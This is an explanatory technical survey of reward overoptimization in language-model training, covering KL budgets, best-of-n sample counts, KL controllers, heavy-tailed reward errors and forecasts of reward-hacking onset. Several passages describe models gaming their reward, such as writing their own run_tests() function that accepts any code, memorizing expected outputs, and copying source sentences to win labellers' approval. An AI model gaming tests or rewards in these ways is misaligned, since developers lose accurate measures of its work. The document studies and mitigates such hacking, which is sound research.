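KL divergence transfers better between reward models than the penalty coefficient β does. Doubling every proxy reward has the same effect on the best policy as halving β, so the same β constrains the policy by different amounts under different reward models. A reward model's scale depends partly on how noisy its labels were, so Gao and colleagues, who used noiseless labels, had to rescale their proxies.

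Label noise is also the easiest thing to get wrong in a rehearsal. Human judges disagree with one another, and a proxy trained on error-free labels will probably tolerate more optimization than one trained on human labels. Aouad and colleagues added noise by converting each difference in gold reward into a probability with the Bradley-Terry formula, then drawing the label at random with that probability. As a result, 33.6% of the labels differed from the noiseless ones. A developer could adjust the noise until the artificial labels disagree about as often as human labels do.

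Other differences are harder to remove. The strong model and the proxy are both language models trained on similar text, so they may share errors that people would not make. If training exploits a shared error, the gold reward keeps rising and the rehearsal puts the peak too late. The strong model may also resist the kind of persuasion that misled the hurried reviewers in Wen, Zhong and colleagues' experiment, in which case the rehearsal omits a fault that the real labels will contain. The earlier experiment with ten Llama reward models showed that the choice of strong model also matters. Repeating the rehearsal with two or three strong models gives some idea of the uncertainty.

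A rehearsal with best-of-n takes much less compute, but it can't be used to set a budget in nats for reinforcement learning. If the real run will use more labels than the rehearsal did, the budget can be corrected using the scaling law. For example, going from 50,000 to 200,000 comparisons would add log 4, or about 1.4 nats, to a best-of-n budget.

Fortunately, a KL budget for reinforcement learning doesn't have to be very accurate. Quality in the fitted curve depends on the square root of the KL divergence, which softens errors:

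| Budget relative to the real peak, in nats | Share of peak gain kept |
|---|---|
| one quarter | 85% |
| one half | 95% |
| the same | 100% |
| twice | 92% |
| four times | 61% |

A rehearsal is more likely to put the peak too late than too early, so it is sensible to set the budget at about half the divergence at which the rehearsal peaked. If the rehearsal was right, the run loses 5% of the possible gain. If the real peak comes at only a quarter of the rehearsed divergence, the run still gets 92% of the possible gain, compared with 61% under the full budget. These percentages assume that the curve has the same shape in the real run as in the synthetic one.

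### Forecasting when reward hacking takes over

When the proxy is a program, such as a set of tests for code, the danger is often a specific loophole. The model finds a way to pass the tests without solving the problem, and training reinforces it. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) argues that such hacking depends on the dynamics of training as well as on flaws in the reward. If so, a developer might be able to predict when hacking will take over and set the run length accordingly.

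In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) built a simulator for this purpose. They define the onset of reward hacking as the first training step at which at least half of the model's answers exploit the loophole. Their data come from 325 reinforcement learning runs covering 33 training recipes. Each recipe is a combination of a starting model, an order of problems and settings such as the learning rate. The runs used GRPO and LoRA adapters on Qwen3 models with 0.6 or 4 billion parameters and took about 9,000 GPU-hours.

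Most of the runs used 992 programming problems with a deliberate loophole. The prompt told the model that a function called run_tests() would evaluate its code, but did not show the function. The model could therefore earn full reward by writing its own version that accepted any code. In a second environment, the model could earn full reward by memorizing the example outputs in the prompt.

The starting model's rate of hacking poorly predicted when onset would occur. Some models that hacked more often before training took longer to reach onset, and the same model reached it at very different times under different recipes. Onset time also varied between runs of the same recipe, so Deng and colleagues forecast a distribution rather than a single time.

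In place of a language model, the simulator stores the probabilities that an answer to each problem is correct, a hack or neither. At each step, it uses those probabilities to draw random answers to the problems that the recipe schedules, then compares each answer's reward with the others for the same problem, as GRPO does. It then updates the probabilities for all problems, because learning to hack on one makes hacking more likely on others. The researchers estimated how strongly problems influence one another from a few real runs. Repeating the simulation 100 times gives the distribution.

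In the main test, the simulator was fitted to ten runs of the 0.6-billion-parameter model under a single recipe, then used to forecast eight unseen recipes for the 4-billion-parameter model. Its forecasts of the median onset were off by 11.3% on average. Baseline estimates from five real runs of each recipe were off by 23.5%. The simulator also ranked the recipes better, with a rank correlation of 0.85 against the baseline's 0.67. The baseline did worse partly because five runs of such a variable process give a noisy median.

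The average includes one recipe, with a lower learning rate, on which both methods had exactly zero error. Hacking probably never became dominant in those runs, since the researchers record the last training step as the onset in such cases. Without this recipe, the errors are about 13% and 27%. The two methods were almost equally accurate for the early end of the distribution, which matters most for a cautious budget.

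The ten small runs took about 133 GPU-hours, and a single run of the larger model takes about 49, so in principle the simulator saves compute once there are three candidate recipes to test. This comparison leaves out the compute needed to measure the starting model's behavior. For that, the researchers sampled 1,024 answers to each problem, about a million in total, which is roughly 17 times as many as an average training run generates.

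The forecasts can also help a developer choose a recipe that allows a longer run. Deng and colleagues used the simulator to select four orderings of the same problems and trained real models on them. Hacking began 96.6% later on average than with four standard orderings, and accuracy without hacking, measured before hacking began, was 4.7% higher in relative terms. Putting easy problems first, a common practice, made hacking start earlier, possibly because the hard problems then come together late in training, when few correct answers compete with the hacks.

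Drawing more answers per problem also led to earlier hacking. GRPO can reinforce a hack only after the model has produced one. If 1% of answers to a problem are hacks, a group of 16 has a 15% chance of containing at least one, and a group of 64 has a 47% chance.

The simulator can also identify problems from which hacking is likely to spread. The three highest-ranked problems in the memorization environment all led to shortcuts instead of solutions. For one of them, the code returned the expected outputs for three inputs and zero for everything else. A developer could inspect or repair such problems before an expensive run.

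These forecasts require reference runs on the same pool of problems and a reliable detector for the hack. With a learned reward model, there is usually no clear boundary to detect, because answers may just gradually become longer or more flattering. Even for code, onset is a late point to stop, since half of the answers already exploit the loophole by then. A careful developer would look for the step where simulated hacking first reaches a few percent, but Deng and colleagues tested their forecasts only at the 50% threshold.

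## Best-of-n: choosing the number of samples

In best-of-n sampling, the amount of optimization depends on n, the number of answers drawn per prompt. Developers can change n at any time, even after release. If the answers are worse than expected, lowering n from 100 to 10 immediately restores the earlier behaviour, because the model's weights never changed.

Overshooting also does little harm, as the curves fitted by Gao and colleagues showed, because KL divergence grows no faster than log n. A stricter limit is that no answer can become more than n times as likely as it was under the reference policy, because best-of-n can only return one of its n draws. A bad answer that the model gives once in 100,000 attempts will appear at most once in 1,000 under best-of-100. Reinforcement learning has no such limit and can turn a very rare answer into the usual one.

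### Why more samples can still hurt

Drawing more samples raises the chance of finding a better answer, but also of finding one that the reward model scores too highly. Suppose one answer in a thousand has a flaw that earns the highest possible score. Best-of-n selects such an answer whenever one is drawn, which happens about 1% of the time with 10 samples, 10% with 100 and 63% with 1,000. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun et al., 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who overestimated the item's value most.

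For problems with right and wrong answers, Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, describe the process as a contest between two groups of scores. Assume that the scores of right answers follow a normal distribution with mean μ₁ and standard deviation σ₁, and those of wrong answers one with mean μ₂ and standard deviation σ₂. With few samples, the means matter most, so selection helps if right answers score higher on average. With many samples, the spread matters most, because the highest of n normal draws lies about √(2 log n) standard deviations above the mean. If wrong answers have the wider spread, their best score eventually overtakes the best score among right answers. Setting the two maxima equal gives the approximate crossover:

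n* ≈ exp( (μ₁ − μ₂)² / (2(σ₂ − σ₁)²) )

The crossover point is very sensitive to the difference in standard deviations. If the means differ by 1, the crossover comes at about 23 samples when the standard deviations differ by 0.4, and at about 260 when they differ by 0.3. It also varies from prompt to prompt, so a single n will be too high for some prompts and too low for others.

Yano and colleagues scored 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 problem-model pairs. Right answers had higher average scores, but wrong answers often had more variance in their scores, a combination that makes accuracy rise and then fall as the number of samples grows.

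They also propose a stopping rule that needs no labels. After at least 32 samples, the rule fits two overlapping normal distributions to the prompt's scores and treats the one with the higher mean as the right answers. Sampling stops if the lower one has the wider spread and the estimated crossover has already passed. With a reward model that was especially prone to hacking, the rule beat plain best-of-n on the datasets where accuracy began to fall, and it used fewer samples. Where accuracy kept rising, it didn't improve accuracy. The rule depends on the scores forming two recognizable groups, with the right answers in the higher one, so it is hard to apply to essays or advice.

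The danger can be slight when n is small. *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (2026) tested agents that sample several candidate actions at each turn and use a selector model to choose one. Of 2,300 attempts that passed their tests, a judge model labelled only 17 as reward hacking, including 9 at n = 4 and 4 at n = 8. The judge checked for open cheating, such as editing the tests or copying the reference solution, so the count excludes answers that were merely overrated.

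### Coverage against error

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block et al., 2025) expresses this trade-off as a mathematical bound on how far best-of-n falls short of a target policy in average true reward. The target can be any policy that gives good answers, and all rewards lie between 0 and a maximum R.

The bound depends on the proxy's typical error, ε, and on coverage, C, which measures how readily the reference policy produces the target's answers. The error ε is the root mean square difference between proxy and true reward on the reference policy's answers. C is the average, over the target's answers, of the target's probability divided by the reference policy's, so a lower C means better coverage. For example, if the reference policy is right 2% of the time and the target gives the same right answers but no wrong ones, C is 50.

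For large enough n, and up to a constant factor, the shortfall is at most:

R · C · log(R/ε) / n + ε√n

The first term shrinks as n grows because a larger pool is more likely to contain an answer as good as the target's. The second term follows from the earlier limit that best-of-n makes no answer more than n times as likely. The proxy's mean squared error can therefore rise from ε² to at most nε², so its average error on the returned answers is at most ε√n.

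The table shows how the terms trade off when R = 1, C = 10 and ε = 0.01, leaving out the constant and the logarithm.

| n | Coverage term | Error term | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.33 | 0.05 | 0.39 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 160 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

At 10,000 samples the bound equals the whole range of the reward, so it guarantees nothing. Ignoring the logarithm, the best n grows as (C/ε)^(2/3), so cutting the reward model's error to a tenth raises the best n by a factor of about 4.6. Developers know neither C nor ε for a new prompt, so they can't calculate n directly from the formula.

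These are worst cases, but Huang and colleagues prove that for some combinations of policy, proxy and true reward, the shortfall does grow like ε√n. They also prove that best-of-n can't always reach the best achievable result, even with a perfectly chosen n. When coverage is good, the best method has a shortfall of roughly ε, while the shortfall of best-of-n may be no smaller than roughly ε^(2/3). For ε = 0.001, these shortfalls are roughly 0.001 and 0.01.

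Choosing n is difficult because raising it both enlarges the search and weakens the restraint on optimizing the proxy reward. Huang and colleagues separate these two effects in their InferenceTimePessimism algorithm. It draws n answers and computes a threshold t from their proxy rewards and a coefficient β. It then goes through the answers, accepting each with a probability proportional to the amount by which its reward exceeds t, and returns the first one accepted. In the ideal version, each answer's reference probability is multiplied by (reward − t)/β if the reward is above t, and by zero otherwise.

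Suppose the reference policy gives four answers equally often, with proxy rewards of 0.9, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.1. At β = 0.1, the threshold is 0.65 and the algorithm returns the first answer 62.5% of the time and the second 37.5% of the time. At β = 0.5, the threshold drops to 0.05 and the probabilities become 42.5%, 37.5%, 17.5% and 2.5%. An answer's probability rises only linearly with its reward, so one very high score can't dominate. No answer becomes more than roughly R/β times as likely as it was under the reference policy, however many samples the algorithm draws.

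With the right β, the shortfall is at most a constant times ε√C, which no method can improve on by more than a constant factor. Extra samples may lower quality towards the level this bound guarantees, but not below it. The right β is about ε/√C, so a developer has to tune β instead of n.

In the experiments, both methods drew up to 8,192 answers per prompt. The table gives the relative change in Mistral-7B's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems, compared with drawing a single answer.

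| Reward model | Best-of-8,192 | InferenceTimePessimism |
|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4 billion parameters) | −12% | +4% |
| Gemma-based (2 billion) | +22% | +25% |
| Llama-based (3 billion) | +58% | +57% |
| ArmoRM (8 billion) | +64% | +53% |

Pessimism prevented harm when the reward model was weak but reduced the gain when it was strong. The comparison favors pessimism because the researchers chose the best β but kept n fixed for best-of-n. When they also tuned n, the two methods performed about equally. Huang and colleagues expected this for tasks with only right and wrong answers. In such tasks every right answer is equally easy to cover, relative to the target, so their theory predicts that a well-chosen n is nearly optimal.

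### Why win rate gives a kinder verdict

A chatbot developer may care less about average reward than about how often people prefer the new answer to the old one. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, therefore analysed the win rate, which is the probability that the returned answer is better than a fresh answer from the reference policy, with ties counting half. They measured the proxy's error by how often it misranks two answers from the reference policy. Under these measures, best-of-n with a well-chosen n is optimal, up to a logarithmic factor, among methods that select from samples.

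This result is consistent with the earlier one because rare answers affect the two measures differently. Suppose 1% of the reference policy's answers have a reward of 1 and the rest have rewards of about 0.5, with small differences among them. Always returning one of the excellent answers gives an average reward of 1 and a win rate of 99.5%. Always returning an answer ranked just below them gives an average reward of about 0.5, but the win rate is still almost 99%. The worst cases for average reward involve rare, high-reward answers that the proxy scores incorrectly. Missing these answers greatly lowers the average reward but hardly changes the win rate.

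Win rate is a natural measure for everyday conversation, where raters only compare answers. It is less suitable where some failures are much worse than others, because it counts dangerous medical advice and a clumsy sentence as one lost comparison each.

Under either measure, n can be too large. In the win-rate bound, the error term grows in proportion to n, since a larger pool contains more answers on which the proxy and the truth disagree. Sriraman and Block propose drawing n answers and returning one at random from the top n/M, where M is a fixed number. With M = 50, a pool of 50 gives ordinary best-of-50, a pool of 500 gives a random choice from the top 10, and a pool of 5,000 gives one from the top 100. The selection pressure stays the same as the pool grows, so more samples only make the cut-off more precise. They prove that this rule keeps the optimal win rate, while the method of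 Huang and colleagues can do arbitrarily worse on that measure.

However, developers still have to choose M, which is about as hard as choosing n. Sriraman and Block therefore expect plain best-of-n to remain the usual choice when developers don't need quality to hold up as the pool grows.

### Softer selection and one-time calibration

Soft best-of-n also draws n answers but chooses among them at random, with probabilities proportional to e^(λ × proxy reward). At λ = 0 every answer is equally likely, and as λ grows the method approaches ordinary best-of-n. For three answers with proxy rewards of 2, 1 and 0, λ = 1 gives probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%, and λ = 3 gives about 95%, 5% and 0.2%. Because soft best-of-n doesn't always choose the top-scoring answer, a single overrated answer does less harm than in ordinary best-of-n, but an excellent one is also chosen less often.

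Khalaf and colleagues developed a procedure called HedgeTune to choose n or λ. It needs a sample of answers with both a proxy reward and a true reward. First, it replaces each proxy reward with its percentile u among the reference policy's answers, from 0 to 1. Let q(u) be the average true reward of answers at that percentile. The winner of best-of-n has the density n·u^(n−1), so the expected true reward is:

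∫ q(u) · n · u^(n−1) du, for u from 0 to 1

HedgeTune finds the n at which the slope of this expression is zero. It uses the same labelled sample for every n, so the developer doesn't have to run and label a separate experiment for each one. A similar equation gives the best λ.

The labels have to cover the answers that best-of-n is likely to select, though. In best-of-100, the winner comes from the top 3% of the reference policy's answers, as ranked by the proxy, about 95% of the time. A random sample of 1,000 labelled answers contains only about 30 of these, so it makes sense to use most of the labels on answers the proxy ranks near the top.

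As n grows, true quality can have no more turning points than q(u) has. If q(u) turns at most once, so does quality, which makes the search easy. Khalaf and colleagues state that quality turns at most once for any bounded true reward, which is too broad. If q(u) rises, dips and then recovers near the top, quality can peak at n = 2, fall until n = 10 and rise again. A developer should therefore check a wide range of n before settling on the first peak.

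One test used 60,000 summaries of a single post, generated by a 1.4-billion-parameter model. The true reward was set equal to the proxy reward except among the highest-scoring summaries, where the true reward fell as the proxy rose. Even when the two rewards differed only on the top 5% of summaries, soft best-of-n with the best λ achieved about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n once n reached about 50.

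A more realistic test used AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, with 12,600 answers to each prompt. An established reward model supplied the gold reward, and the proxies had only 44 million parameters. Where the gold reward declined under ordinary best-of-n, tuning n or λ kept it near its peak. The best λ was zero, which means ignoring the proxy, when a proxy conflicted with the gold reward from the start.

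Khalaf and colleagues also propose Best-of-Poisson, which draws the number of samples for each prompt from a Poisson distribution. If the proxy rewards are uniformly distributed, its KL divergence is at most 0.007 nats above the minimum possible for the same proxy reward. It approximates ideal KL-penalized training without changing any weights, so a developer could use it to try different penalty strengths before a training run.

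All of these settings need true rewards for calibration. Khalaf and colleagues suggest using a stronger model, or a reward model too expensive for everyday use, as the judge. The developer then needs the judge only once, unless the model, the proxy or the mix of prompts changes. If the judge shares the proxy's errors, the calibrated n will be too high.

### Penalizing unfamiliar answers

Softer selection lowers the chance of every high-scoring answer, including the good ones. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, instead lower the scores of answers that look unlike those the model usually gives. Their method reverses an idea from reinforcement learning, where curious agents earn a bonus for reaching states that they can't predict. In "caution", the same kind of prediction error becomes a penalty. (Ensembles of reward models, which a later section covers, estimate uncertainty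 by disagreement instead.)

The method trains a small second network to predict the internal features that a frozen reward model computes for an answer. The language model itself generates the training answers, so this step needs prompts but no labels. The predictions are accurate for familiar answers but tend to be poor for unusual ones. The final score is the proxy reward minus a penalty, which is a weight times the squared prediction error. The penalty takes about as much compute as the proxy reward.

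Yu and colleagues tested this with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and the same small OASST reward model that had performed poorly for Huang and colleagues. They trained the predictor only on GSM8K and also tested it on MATH-500, which has harder maths problems, and BigBench-Hard, which has varied reasoning tasks. The table gives the highest accuracy reached at any n and the accuracy at n = 512.

| Selection by | GSM8K: peak, then n = 512 | MATH-500: peak, then n = 512 | BigBench-Hard: peak, then n = 512 |
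|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy reward | 79.3%, 71.5% | 11.5%, 8.5% | 17.3%, 1.7% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3%, 80.3% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 22.9%, 22.1% |
| Both | 82.6%, 81.1% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |

On GSM8K, the combined score reached a higher peak than the proxy alone and lost only 1.5 points by n = 512, compared with almost 8 for the proxy. The penalty's weight didn't need to be precise. In a separate run, accuracy at n = 512 was 80.2% when the penalty had 60% of the weight and 81.0% when it had 80%. At 20%, accuracy was 72.5%, barely better than the 71.2% without any penalty.

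Using larger networks to compute the penalty halved the prediction error on the features but gave slightly lower accuracy, apparently because these networks also predicted the features of unusual answers well. Replacing the reward model's features with those of a random network, as in Random Network Distillation, an earlier curiosity method, removed most of the penalty's benefit.

On the two harder tasks, the penalty alone beat the combination of penalty and reward model. Adding the reward model did more harm than good there, and it was better to choose the most familiar-looking answer. But a familiar-looking answer can still be wrong. In one example, the reward model ranked a wrong answer first out of 1,000. The answer was long and orderly, but it used one person's amount of laundry in place of another's and lacked the final line that the prompt required. The penalty moved it down to 996th.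 Yu and colleagues think this was probably because of the missing line, so the penalty may have caught the format error and not the faulty reasoning.

The penalty suits maths problems with a fixed layout, where the right answer usually resembles other right answers. In creative writing or research, where the best answer may be unusual, it could rule out the answer the developer wants. The experiments don't include such tasks.

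### A test with robots

The repairs have had more modest success outside text. Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking...*, applied best-of-n to a model that controls a simulated robot arm. At each decision, the model proposed up to 75 short sequences of movements. A simulator predicted the outcome of each, and the sequence with the best score for safety and progress was chosen. The researchers made this verifier imperfect by adding noise to the predicted positions of objects or by making the simulated arm respond too weakly or too strongly. They tested 60 cases, ten times each.

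On average, more samples still helped. Going from 1 to 75 candidates raised the share of tasks completed safely from 43.8% to 47.0%, compared with 49.8% for a perfect verifier. But the trend reversed sharply in some tasks. In the hardest group involving human safety, with an over-responsive simulated arm, safe completion fell from 82% at n = 30 to 70% at n = 75.

Khattar and colleagues applied a safety-first rule to stored decisions, accepting only movements that the noisy verifier predicted to be safe. The chosen movement was actually unsafe in 95 decisions with 5 candidates and in 161 with 75. A filter that relies on the verifier's predictions can't catch these cases, because the verifier predicts no violation.

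At n = 75, soft best-of-n raised safe completion from 48.7% to 53.0% with an under-responsive simulated arm and from 47.8% to 52.2% with an over-responsive one, but only from 44.5% to 45.8% with noisy positions. Each result used a different value of λ, chosen after seeing the outcomes, so a developer who had to fix one value in advance would probably gain less.

The researchers also used the accurate simulator to recalibrate the weights on safety and progress. This raised safe completion in the human-safety group to 86% at n = 75. But across the 57 cases held out from calibration, the new weights made almost no difference with the over-responsive arm and worsened results with the under-responsive one. A calibration that works well for one group of tasks may fail on others, which also matters for a language model that has to answer every kind of prompt.

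### The price of leaving the weights alone

Best-of-n takes n times as much compute to generate answers as sampling once per prompt, and the reward model has to score all n answers. Generating them in parallel shortens the wait for users but doesn't reduce the total compute. Fine-tuning takes a lot of compute up front, but afterwards each prompt needs only one answer. For a service with many users, the extra compute per prompt usually limits n long before reward hacking does.

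The reference policy also limits best-of-n, which can only select from the answers the policy samples. If the policy solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, best-of-100 solves it only about 10% of the time, even with a reward model that always ranks a correct solution first. Reinforcement learning can make such a rare solution common by reinforcing it whenever it appears.

Developers can avoid generating n answers for every prompt by fine-tuning the model on the winning answers, so that it learns to give them at the first attempt. They then lose the main safety advantage of best-of-n, because lowering n no longer removes the overrated answers. Repeated rounds also multiply the effective n. If the model learns to reproduce best-of-10 exactly, each of its answers is as good, by the proxy's ranking, as the best of ten original ones. Applying best-of-10 to that model is then equivalent to best-of-100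 on the original, and a third round is equivalent to best-of-1,000. Imperfect imitation weakens the effect, but a developer who keeps n as low as 10 can still go far past the peak by running too many rounds. Saving a checkpoint after each round allows the developer to return to an earlier model.

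## Online reinforcement learning: KL penalties, schedules and resets

Unlike best-of-n, online reinforcement learning changes the model itself, and without a restraint it keeps doing so as long as the proxy reward can rise. The usual restraint is a KL penalty, which Gao and colleagues found acts much like early stopping. Developers have since learned to adjust the penalty during a run, to update the reference policy, and in some cases to drop the penalty. How well each of these works depends heavily on the kind of reward.

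### What a fixed penalty does

Let π* be the best policy for a given β: the reference policy's probabilities times e^(reward/β), divided by a constant Z. Substituting π* into the standard objective gives:

average proxy reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref) = β log Z − β × KL(π ‖ π*)

Z doesn't depend on the policy being trained, so maximizing the left side means minimizing the policy's distance from π*. Once the policy reaches π*, no further step can improve the objective.

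In the earlier example, training with β = 0.05 settles at 75% good, 2% middling and 23% bad answers. The proxy scores the bad answer at 0.64 and the good one at 0.54, but the bad answer is now eleven times as likely as it was under the reference policy, so its penalty is larger. After the penalty, all three answers score 0.52, so shifting probability between them gains nothing.

A fixed penalty therefore means choosing β instead of a stopping time. In the example, a run at β = 0.09 can continue indefinitely and stay near the peak, while a run at β = 0.02 settles well below the untrained model.

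If the proxy rewards of the reference policy's answers follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s, the policy settles at a KL divergence of s²/(2β²) from the reference policy. Halving β therefore quadruples the divergence and doubles its square root, which is the measure of distance in Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning. On that curve, a run at half the ideal β ends up with 61% of the peak gain and a run at twice the ideal β with 85%, so a developer who is unsure of the ideal β is safer choosing a larger value.

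In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) rescaled their reward models to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 on the reference policy's answers, to keep the reward on a known scale. They used β = 0.03 for summaries of Reddit posts. With s = 1, this β puts the resting point more than 500 nats away, so the developer probably stops such a run before it gets there. Even with larger penalties, reaching the resting point takes time. On a test task with a known reward, their policies still earned clearly less than the best possible reward for their divergence after 2 million samples, though longer training closed most of the gap.

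Developers can also revise β after training. *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* shows how to compute the resting point for another β from a model that has already reached its own. *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (2024) gives each answer a probability proportional to:

π_ref(answer) × (π(answer) / π_ref(answer))^λ

The result is the resting point for β/λ. In the three-answer example, a developer who trained at β = 0.02 could set λ to 0.22 and recover the much better policy for β = 0.09. This method needs both models at generation time. It is exact only for whole answers, and only if the run reached its resting point. Applying it token by token gives an approximation.

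No value of β protects against an error that the policy can exploit close to home. Ziegler and colleagues' summarization models, trained with fixed penalties, learned to copy. The model for Reddit posts copied whole sentences 71% of the time, and the one for news articles 98% of the time. Labellers preferred these summaries to human-written ones in 96% and 84% of comparisons, and Ziegler and colleagues suspect that some of them checked for copying as a quick test of accuracy. The untrained model already copied now and then, so training only had to make a familiar habit more common. (Copying did keep the summaries truthful: 26 of 30 and 29 of 30 were accurate, compared with 6 of 30 for the untrained model on each dataset.)

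### Steering toward a target divergence

Runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences, which made them hard to compare. Ziegler and colleagues therefore let β vary in some experiments and fixed the divergence instead. After each measurement, their controller computes the relative error and updates β:

e = (measured KL − target KL) / target KL, limited to between −0.2 and 0.2

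new β = old β × (1 + 0.1 × e)

The penalty grows if the policy has moved too far and shrinks if it is still close. The three updates below use invented readings to show each case, with a target of 6 nats and a starting β of 0.1.

| Measured KL (nats) | Relative error | Error after the limit | New β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | −0.50 | −0.20 | 0.0980 |
| 6.6 | +0.10 | +0.10 | 0.0990 |
| 9.0 | +0.50 | +0.20 | 0.1010 |

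The limit lets β change by at most 2% per update, so doubling it takes at least 35 updates. This keeps one noisy reading from disrupting the run, but it also makes the controller slow to respond. Every run starts with a divergence of zero, so β shrinks by 2% per update until the policy gets near the target divergence. If that takes 50 updates, β will have fallen to 36% of its starting value by the time the penalty is needed, and the policy may overshoot the target.

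Ziegler and colleagues set KL targets of 6 nats for vivid description and 10 nats for cheerful text. People preferred continuations from the models trained on only 5,000 human comparisons per style to the original model's in 86% and 88% of cases. Because labellers judged only style, the KL penalty was part of the task and had to keep the text coherent and on topic.

A controller lets you set the KL budget directly, whatever the scale of the reward, but it matters whether that budget is per answer or per token. Ziegler and colleagues measured KL over a whole continuation of 24 tokens, so a budget of 6 nats averages 0.25 nats per token. *Pixelis* (2026), which trains models to reason about images, instead keeps the average divergence per token between 0.10 and 0.20 nats. Its target of 0.15 adds up to 150 nats over a 1,000-token answer. With a per-token target, the total divergence also rises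 whenever training makes the answers longer.

The controller in *Pixelis* also responds to the accumulated error and to the latest change in the error. This is meant to bring the divergence to its target sooner and with less overshoot. The settings are intended to give a rise time under 200 steps and an overshoot below 10%.

An adaptive KL controller that reacts late can disrupt the run. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023) compares PPO with and without adaptive control. PPO reached a high proxy reward without the controller, but at a very large divergence. When the controller was used, the proxy reward began to fall partway through, because the policy had already moved far and the penalty came to outweigh the reward. The controller causes the fall in such a run, so developers can't use it to locate the peak in true quality.

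The policy also keeps changing after it reaches the KL target. It can raise the proxy reward by replacing some answers with others while the divergence stays the same, and Gao and colleagues' experiment suggests that this does not necessarily improve quality. A developer who uses a KL target therefore still needs to limit the number of steps.

### When a small divergence is no protection

A KL penalty keeps the policy close to the reference policy, on the assumption that a nearby policy can't exploit the proxy very much. Kwa and colleagues proved that this assumption fails if the proxy's error is heavy-tailed.

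Suppose the probability that the proxy reward overstates an answer's quality by more than t is 1/t² under the reference policy. Errors above a million then occur once in a trillion answers. A second policy behaves like the reference policy, except that it gives one of these answers once in every 10,000 attempts. Its average proxy reward is at least 100 higher, yet its KL divergence from the reference policy is only about 0.002 nats. Average true quality hardly changes, because 9,999 in 10,000 answers are the same. With even rarer and more extreme answers, the policy could get the same gain in proxy reward at a smaller divergence.

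If the chance of an error above t is e^(−t), the error is light-tailed, and the same trick requires a KL divergence of about 100 nats, which a penalty can easily prevent.

If the proxy reward is heavy-tailed, the constant Z in the formula for the resting point is infinite for every β. The objective then has no maximum, so the run has no resting point.

Holding the divergence at a target doesn't solve the problem either. Kwa and colleagues imagine a policy in which training can adjust the quality of ordinary answers, how often hacked answers occur, and how extreme they are. At a fixed divergence, training can make the hacks more extreme only by giving up some quality or by hacking less often. Once the hacks earn enormous rewards, giving up quality reduces the total reward less than hacking less often does. They think average quality would probably end up near the reference policy's.

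The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that in ordinary penalized training, reward and divergence would both keep growing, and true quality might grow with them. Setting a fixed maximum on the reward for each answer rules out this particular failure. If the developer caps only the average reward, a policy can still reach the cap with a few extreme answers, and the penalty then pulls its other answers back to the reference policy.

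The two open reward models that looked mostly light-tailed in the researchers' tests were a 1.4-billion-parameter model and Starling, which has 7 billion parameters. The researchers scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and also used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. The smaller model's rewards looked approximately normal, as did Starling's on the Llama texts. Starling's rewards for random tokens were ambiguous, with one outlier that could indicate a heavy tail.

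A sample of n responses can't reveal events much rarer than 1 in n, so Kwa and colleagues also searched directly for token sequences that Starling scored highly. The best one was so improbable that a policy using it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13 nats from the Llama model, for a gain of only about 0.02 in average reward. Such a small gain for so much divergence suggests that the theorem doesn't describe these reward models, but it is weaker evidence about future ones. Also, if a reward is light-tailed, its errors are probably light-tailed too, but this isn't guaranteed.

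### Dropping the penalty for answers that a program can check

In mathematics and programming, a program can often check the final answer, so many developers train without a learned reward model. *DAPO* (2025), an open training system for reasoning models, gives a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and −1 for a wrong one. It omits the KL penalty, which in preference training keeps the model close to where it began, and treats it as unnecessary because a model has to move far from its starting point to learn to reason at length.

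*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) notes that the later reports on GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3 also describe training without the KL penalty, while Kimi K2 kept it.

The case for keeping the KL penalty comes from very long training runs. In *Scaling Up RL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model at NVIDIA for about 16,000 GPU-hours on about 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic and instruction following. They argue that dropping the penalty makes sense mainly for a base model that has had no supervised fine-tuning. Their starting model could already write coherent reasoning, and they found that a tiny penalty (β = 0.0001) made training more stable.

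The penalty also helped keep the model's answers varied. When its answers to a problem become nearly identical, GRPO has little to compare, so learning stalls. In a test without the penalty, variety dropped sharply early on. A small penalty slowed the drop, and so did a technique from *DAPO* that makes it easier to raise the probability of unlikely tokens.

But as the run went on, the penalty grew until it dominated the objective and updates became small. Liu and colleagues therefore occasionally replaced the reference policy with a recent copy of the model and cleared the optimizer's memory of past updates. Each replacement resets the divergence to zero, so the policy can keep changing.

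The researchers made these resets when validation scores fell or stopped improving. Extending the first stage without a reset caused a sharp drop on programming problems, whereas resetting and then training with the same settings brought further improvement. In a later stage, answers suddenly grew longer because the model repeated itself and failed to stop, so the researchers added a penalty for answers without a proper ending. After eight stages, the model had improved on its starting point by 14.7% in mathematics, 13.9% in programming and 54.8% on logic puzzles.

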